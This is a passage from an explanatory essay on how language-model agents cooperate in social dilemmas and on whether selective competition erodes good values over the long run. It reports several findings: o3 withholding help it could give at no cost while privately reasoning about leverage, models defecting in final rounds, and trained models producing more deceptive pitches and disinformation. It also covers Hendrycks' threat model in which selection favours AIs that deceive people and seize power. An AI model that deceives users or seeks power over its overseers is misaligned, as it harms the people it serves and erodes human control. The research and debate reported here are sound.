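A prompt can also supply part of the moral reasoning. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish stock can recover fully each time, and each agent catches 120 tons over 12 months. Most of the models tested in 2024 ruined the resource almost immediately, and each agent got only about 20 tons. The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last all 12 months in 53% of runs.

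Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory to tell it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The Kantian weight measures an agent's concern for the same question. With the added sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average and each agent gained 29 more units.

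This is the clearest case where adding something like moral reasoning to a group of language models made all of them better off. But the sentence also told the agents how much they could safely take, which a selfish agent needs to know too, so that information may explain the improvement. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable amount in a separate test also kept the resource going longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar experiment from 2025 in which agents managed a resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences, which is strategic deliberation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some agents only the number and others only the question.

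All five agents received the sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that universalizes would do against one that doesn't. If four agents each took a tenth of the fish every month, which all five could do indefinitely, and the fifth took twice as much, the stock would shrink by 20% a month. After a year the greedy agent would have caught about 93 tons and the others about 47 each. It would have caught 120 tons by taking a tenth like the others, but it would still have twice as much as any of them. If agents multiplied in proportion to their catch, greedy agents would become more common. An agent could catch even more, 170 tons, by taking a tenth for 11 months and then everything the others left in the twelfth.

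Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents, but without the universalization sentence. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 to 35. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large amount at first, and the others persuaded it to take less.

### Newer models

Results from 2026 weaken the case that reasoning is the main cause of selfish play. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model was a better predictor of its rate than its reasoning ability was. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended thinking and 39.8% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time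 with extended thinking and 28.5% without it.

These comparisons are between some reasoning and more reasoning, because the models also wrote visible explanations of their choices. The range from 1.5% to 71.5% also calls for some caution, because Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once in each game, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do.

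Prompts and opponents can matter as much as reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's one-off prisoner's dilemma, but only 20% in Backmann and colleagues' neutral games, where half of its opponents always defected. Adding a moral story to those games raised its rate by 48 points. Instructing it to list reasoning steps had lowered its rate by about 60 points in the public goods game, but that instruction also changed the prompt.

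Models can also stop cooperating without explicit reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that in one social dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning turned off cooperated 87% of the time when given no history and 25% of the time when given 80 earlier rounds. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time, regardless of how much history it was given.

Some of the older models' generosity may have come from confusion. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested models on a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can all reason before answering, cooperated almost every time. Older models without this ability cooperated less reliably, which suggests they didn't always understand which choice would benefit them. But de Melo and colleagues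 point out that the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training.

Better reasoning doesn't always help a model understand its situation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything themselves, yet OpenAI's o3 withheld help and wrote privately about leverage and bargaining positions. Li and Shirado suggest that this sort of mistake may arise because researchers developed some early reasoning techniques to beat people at poker, where one player can win only what another loses.

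### The last round

Most of Affonso's games had a known length of ten rounds, so a selfish player had nothing to lose by defecting in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and none of the last. Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 57% of last rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

In the prisoner's dilemma these models played, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The table shows what the three styles would earn over ten rounds if followed with perfect consistency. The first style is tit-for-tat, and the second is the same except that it always defects in the last round.

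| | Against a reciprocator | Against a last-round defector | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| **Last-round defector** | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 14 | 14 | 10 |

Last-round defectors would displace reciprocators, and everyone's average payoff would fall from 30 to 28. Defection would then spread to earlier rounds, since a player who also defected in the ninth round would earn 30 against a last-round defector. Average payoffs also fall in Bear and Rand's model when dual-process cooperators displace intuitive cooperators.

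Affonso found that explanations by Anthropic's models, including Opus, mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as those by other companies' models, and that the company's leading models mention them even in the last round. This is the closest these tournaments come to moral reflection, and in the table it lowers a reciprocator's score by one or two points per game. But it may not be what drives the choice, since Affonso can't rule out that these models simply don't apply the argument for defecting at the end.

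None of these tournaments let successful models multiply. The table shows what would happen if they did, assuming each model kept its style of play. But styles vary a lot between versions from the same company. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also shape a model's reasoning. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and its reasoning for each. Twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between the messages. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict what the readers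 would think.

With the second version, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time. Human judges agreed, choosing the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, according to GPT-4o, which checked them. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. (El and Zou's abstract pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method, so its figures look different.)

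El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in two models. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the posts still won slightly more than half the time.

Dishonesty can't account for most of Llama's success in sales, although El and Zou call this a bargain in which a model gives up honesty to win. If the trained model had checked every pitch, withheld the misleading 2.60% and lost all of those comparisons, it would still have won about 53% of the time. With the first version of the training, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its pitches won only 50.1% of the time, so the extra dishonesty barely helped it win. A model that reflected on whether its message was true would have lost little in this contest,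 as long as GPT-4o caught most of the misleading pitches.

The training rewarded whatever reasoning came before a winning message, whether or not that reasoning had helped. This is selection on a very small scale, with one pass through 1,024 examples for each task. It shows that a competitor's scruples can weaken even when nobody intends it and the weaker scruples aren't the reason it won.

### From language models to other agents

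The payoff calculations in these games apply to any players who behave in the same way, whether they are people, animals or programs. The effect of reasoning on behaviour is much less likely to carry over from one kind of player to another. Language models learn from texts that include discussions of these games, and companies then train them to be helpful. If a model answers generously at first but argues for free-riding after reasoning, it may have learned the generosity from the training and the argument from the texts. People don't clearly show the same pattern, since the 21-laboratory replication found no overall effect of time pressure on giving.

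Language models also compete for users, which the points don't measure. Someone who uses a model to negotiate sees what it earns for her. If she compares o1 with GPT-4o in the same group, o1 looks better. She would have to compare whole groups to notice that those with more o1s earn less. Even then she might choose o1, because she can't control which models everyone else uses.

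## Reflective values in long-run competition for resources

People who choose the language model that earns them the most also select among the models' values, whether or not they mean to. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked where such selection leads over centuries or longer. They compare whole value systems, meaning the ends and principles that guide how a person, firm or civilization uses its resources. A value system succeeds if its holders gain a growing share of all resources. Some of the arguments concern moral reflection, since people who stop to ask what is worth doing may fall behind while they think. Others concern only the values, regardless of how their holders arrived at them. Nobody has data on competition over such long periods, so the evidence consists of arguments and simple calculations.

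### Costs that compound and costs that don't

Suppose two communities start with equal capital, and each could grow at 3% a year, compounded continuously. In one of them, people consider how each venture would affect others and turn some down every year, which lowers growth to 2%. After t years, this community's share of all capital is

1/(1 + e^(0.01t)).

Alternatively, it might stop investing for ten years while its members decide what they value, and then grow at 3% like its rival.

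| Years from the start | Share if reflection lowers growth to 2% | Share if reflection takes one ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 48% | 43% |
| **30** | 43% | 43% |
| **100** | 27% | 43% |
| **500** | 0.7% | 43% |

The pause does more damage for the first 30 years and much less after that. These rates are assumed, because nobody has measured whether moral reflection slows growth, or by how much. The damage from a pause also depends on how fast the rival is growing. If the rival grew at 30% a year, a ten-year pause would leave the reflective community with less than 5%. But if the rival grew at 3%, and the community learned something during the pause that raised its own growth from 3% to 3.1%, it would catch up 300 years after resuming.

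A cost can also recur every year without compounding. Suppose reflection convinces the community to spend a fixed sum each year, equal to 1% of its original capital, on people who can't support themselves. As the community's capital grows, this sum becomes a smaller fraction of it, and the community's share settles at 40%. The share falls towards zero only when the cost grows along with the community's wealth, as a tithe would.

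The reflective community can grow richer even as its share of total wealth shrinks. After 500 years of 2% annual growth, it owns about 22,000 times what it started with. It is in danger only if its rival can outbid it for something scarce, such as land, or take its property by force.

### The case that competition wears values away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways long-run competition could go badly if people could run and copy minds as software, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialized programs that perform them more efficiently, until nothing conscious is left. In the other, conscious beings survive but work all the time, because those who spend time on humour, art or friendship fall behind. Bostrom suggested that humans may have evolved some of these pastimes to advertise their abilities, and that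 future minds might have more efficient ways to prove theirs. He argued that under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy that changed what it takes to succeed could prevent these outcomes.

In Bostrom's argument, a mind that makes time for leisure falls further behind its competitors over time, because spending a tenth of its time on music loses it a tenth of its output however rich it becomes. But Bostrom assumes that consciousness and play would be inefficient. Whether a mind could do the same work without consciousness is an open empirical question.

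The economist Robin Hanson argues from history. He thinks early humans used moral norms to suppress violent competition within their bands, but that their intelligence grew mainly through strategic plotting with allies, which they often hid by talking about morality and pretending to serve the group. In his account, the main causes of later change were war in farming societies and capitalism in industrial ones. Norms adapted to both, for example when religions came to support wars.

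Hanson thinks selection on culture has been weak in recent times, so values have drifted in directions that societies may be unable to sustain. He also sees little point in preserving values that are changing so fast anyway, so he doesn't conclude that people should set up a world government to protect their values from competition. He thinks people who want something like open inquiry to last have to combine it with practices that compete well. One reader asked why psychopaths are so rare if ruthless traits are more adaptive. Frank's model suggests one answer, because cheats in the model do well only while they are rare enough that honest people stop checking for them. Hanson's claims about what made our ancestors clever are empirical, but it is hard to find evidence for motives that people were trying to hide.

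Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems. He expects companies and militaries under competitive pressure to produce agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. More generally, he argues that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, says the conditions for natural selection are present because many developers make different, competing systems.

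*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defines selfish behavior by its effects, not its motives. Under this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder for humans to understand, because people then lose some control. An AI could do this after sincere moral reflection and still count as selfish.

AI systems vary and compete. Whether selfish ones win depends on what developers and customers reward and whether they can detect the traits they dislike. Selection can also weaken scruples that barely put an agent at a disadvantage, as it did in El and Zou's models. Hendrycks doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable, and he proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

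### Expanding now and enjoying later

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that a civilization with good values could expand almost as fast as one that cared only about expansion. He imagined two civilizations that set out at about the same time to settle an empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each star and send the copies on.

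The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until their probes reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then use the resources behind them to create happy lives. To do this, their probes have to carry an extra instruction, which might take up a billionth of the stored data. Since data would be a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, which is less than four days at close to the speed of light. Accidents and differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

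The Eudaimonians would still have plenty of time for moral reflection. They could instruct the probes to obey later orders, then spend millions of years deciding what makes a life good while the probes travelled.

The argument holds only if the race ends, because if there were always more unclaimed galaxies, even a trillionth would eventually add up. Shulman pointed out that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which astronomers can check, but his figures for the probes are guesses. He also assumed that the probes would keep their goals, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. That protects against accidental mutation, but not against the variation Hendrycks has in mind, which developers introduce on purpose.

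Hanson replied that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. Another reader objected that the Eudaimonians might have to use everything they gained to defend it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019) proposed a more general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that if an AI that doesn't share human values can do something to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can do something analogous and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning people can use it for whatever they later decide they want.

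The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Suppose a trader's capital earns 3% a year and she gives away a third of that return. For every dollar she starts with, she will have $7.40 after a century and will have given away $3.20. If she instead copies a greedy rival and reinvests everything, she will have $20.10 to give. But she will have given nothing to people who were hungry in the first year. Copying therefore suits values that can be served later, and moral reflection may convince someone that hers require giving sooner.

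Christiano said he was assuming the claim for the sake of argument, and he listed ways it could fail. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build for goals whose success is easy to check, so a firm that wants clicks could get more out of its systems than a charity that wants people to become wiser. Simple goals may be easier for people to coordinate around. Acting on some values requires living humans to work out how to use the resources, and humans are easy to harm. Other values spread because they are easy to argue for. Some people will carelessly hand their resources to AI systems that don't share their values.

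Even a one-time loss can be large. Christiano suggested that if some people care less than average about the distant future, others who want to influence it gain a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, objected that people might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more, and by then much of the future's potential value could be gone. If one of two equally wealthy communities spends nine tenths of its capital before deciding this, it will have only 9% of their combined capital, even if it grows as fast as the other from then on. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people failing to understand or care about the long term.

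The assumption also relies on one side's loss being the other's gain. A small game from online discussion of the idea shows what can happen when this isn't true. Two sides, A and B, compete to control the future. Each values its own victory at 3 and the ruin of both at 0. B values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, because it would much rather have B in charge than nobody left alive.

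In a game between two agents, A and B, each values its own victory at 3 and ruin at 0. A values B's victory at 2, while B gives A's victory no value. A moves first and can surrender, attack or wait. An attack succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ruins both. If A waits, B has the same options, and if B also waits, each wins half the time. B would attack, since attacking gives it an expected 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and waiting gives it 1.5. A therefore expects 1.2 from waiting, 1.8 from attacking and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. If A had cared only about its own victory, it would have attacked and won 60% of the time. A could still attack as B would, but it doesn't because it cares what happens to the world if the attack fails.

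### Values that keep a handicap

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the fullest account of when copying fails. By goodness, Carlsmith means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, concern for the weak and "adequate reflection on the good itself". Reflection might affect who wins, but it is also one of the things competition might destroy. He assumes that a good long-run future needs some powerful agents who are trying to bring it about.

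Carlsmith distinguishes doing work from having the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. He thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, but human values could still compete if AI systems served them. He then sets aside the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the values their owners choose, and asks whether good values would still be a disadvantage because of their content.

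Carlsmith also distinguishes this disadvantage from races that leave everyone worse off. Two countries building huge arsenals would both prefer smaller ones, so they have a reason to agree to limits. He is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to enforce. A hypothetical AI that wanted only paperclips would also join them, since it wants resources left over at the end.

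A locust, in Carlsmith's sense, wants to consume resources as fast as possible and has no other use for them. If burning a whole galaxy would increase the speed of travel to the next one by 1%, a locust would burn it at once, while someone who wanted to live in the galaxy, or even turn it into paperclips, would hesitate. No agreement could benefit both sides, because the locust wants the waste.

Carlsmith lists several less exotic handicaps:

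| What good values may require | What a rival might do instead |
|---|---|
| **Not lying, cheating or stealing** | Do any of these when it pays |
| **Not using methods that cause suffering** | Use exploitation or tyranny if they work best |
| **Protecting fragile humans** | Leave them unprotected |
| **Keeping values from drifting** | Spend nothing on preventing it |
| **Persuading people of a difficult view** | Spread a more appealing one |
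| **Reflecting and taking care** | Act at once, even by mistake |

The last row concerns moral reflection. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent whose strategy causes a lot of suffering. The agent would be appalled if it thought about this, but it doesn't, and so it gets ahead.

Some of these handicaps would do more damage than others. Protecting a fixed number of humans would take a shrinking share of a growing economy, like the fixed annual sum in the growth calculation, whereas a rule against deception could limit growth in every period. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that people use "values" both for ways of surviving and for goals that have nothing to do with survival. Someone with only a goal can adopt any method that reaches it, but someone who values honest dealing can't copy a liar, because the method is part of what she cares about.

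Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is too little evidence to rule out more successful forms of tyranny. He also admits that he is free to choose which rival to consider. A bad value system might have strict rules of its own, and a system that beats one opponent might lose to another, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Locusts are hypothetical, but Carlsmith thinks agents that first want growth for some purpose may gradually become more like them, as they come to want growth for its own sake.

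Agreements can still help against locusts if everyone else makes them early enough. Other agents could agree never to create beings with such values, or could limit growth, settlement of space or military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this kind of control, and he finds that frightening. Whoever has enough power to prevent new competitors from arising could also impose a tyranny, or keep people from learning and changing. Such power might also fail, since selection can continue inside the organization that is supposed to control it.

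He is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and fight wars, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He thinks such a world could still be very bad.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

One reader replied in 2025 that locusts matter less than Carlsmith fears, because attackers would have to send weapons across enormous distances, so whoever reaches a resource first can probably defend it easily. The reader's personal estimates were about an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, and an average loss of about 20% of the future's value if nothing is done about locusts. The reader acknowledged that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets.

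An advantage for defenders also makes delay more dangerous. Another reply to the talk warned that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect for longer. If two civilizations start from the same place and travel at the same speed, the one that leaves ten years late arrives ten years late everywhere. If its rival can permanently hold whatever it has claimed, that single pause could leave the reflective side with almost nothing rather than 43%.

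### Separating deliberation from competition

The reflective side could avoid this by launching its probes first and thinking afterwards. In 2021 Christiano proposed a general form of this solution, which he called decoupling deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, including through moral reflection, as well as learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars.

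Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who both want time to think. They could agree to stop competing, but they would have to give up economic growth as well as fighting, since either could gain an advantage by growing faster. Under decoupling, each instead has AI systems compete on their behalf. The systems earn money and provide protection, while their owner makes all the important choices about what goals to pursue. Alice can then think for fifty years while her capital grows as fast as Bob's. This only works if the systems reliably do what she wants. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, she has to either use less competitive ones and fall behind or use the most competitive ones and lose control.

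Christiano doubts that deliberation can be completely separated from competition. Alice and Bob need to hear each other's arguments to think well, but each can use those conversations to manipulate the other. This gives each of them a reason to become cleverer as quickly as possible, which is the kind of race they were trying to avoid. They could deliberate apart, but they might become hostile before they met again.

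Knowing who won can also change how the two sides negotiate. Before either knows who will end up with more power, both would gladly promise to treat the loser with respect. If they take fifty years to agree on terms, one of them may already have won and have less reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests that they could start with a short agreement not to look at the result until they have settled the rest.

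Competition may also correct some mistakes in deliberation. At present, a community that reasons badly about the world tends to lose resources to communities that reason better. If AI systems supplied everything such a community needed, it could reach an absurd conclusion about what is worth doing and devote a large part of the universe to it. Christiano thinks careful people would look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and ask whether they still approved of those choices. He also suggests keeping some safer kinds of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

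Paul Christiano and Wei Dai disagree about how much people need the discipline of competition. If only a few communities would go wrong without it, the rest could continue to reflect, but if nearly all would, removing competition might stop moral progress altogether. Christiano has said he sees little empirical evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread.
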